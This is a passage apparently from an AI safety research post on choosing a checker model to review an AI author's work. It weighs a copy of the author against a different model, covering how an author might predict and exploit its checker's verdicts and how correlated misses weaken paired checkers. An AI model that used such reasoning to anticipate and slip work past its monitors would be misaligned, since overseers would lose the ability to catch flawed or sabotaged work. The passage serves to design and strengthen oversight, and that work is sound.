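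Using a different model as the checker should make its individual verdicts harder for the author to predict, because the evidence for self-simulation is strongest for short answers. It would help less against predictions of broad tendencies, such as how strict the checker is, because Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models base these on general beliefs. The models they tested also predicted poorly, which limits how much an author could gain from such predictions. These conclusions are inferences from other tasks, since none of these studies asked an author to predict a checker's verdicts.

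### The case for a copy

A copy is as capable as the author, whereas a trusted model is often less capable. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks correct answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. If an author is right 90% of the time and a checker that compares the author's answers with its own is right 60% of the time, the checker will reject correct answers to at least 30% of the questions. Developers would soon ignore so many false alarms. A weak checker may also miss subtle flaws because it doesn't understand the work well enough.

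A copy may also predict the author's behavior better than an outsider can. By considering what it would do in the author's place, it could look for mistakes missing from any description of the model. If a copy has the same advantage over outsiders that Binder and colleagues' trained models had on short answers, it could help decide which parts of the work to examine closely.

The copy loses this advantage if it doesn't have the information the author saw, because it will then simulate the wrong situation. Its predictions about the author's tendencies may also be too optimistic, which is a reason to ask it about AI agents in general instead of about the author.

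Developers can also pair a copy with a different model and accept only work that both approve. If each misses 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss 9%. If they make similar mistakes, so that the second misses 60% of the flaws that the first misses, both miss 18%, which is twice as many but still fewer than the 30% that either would miss alone.
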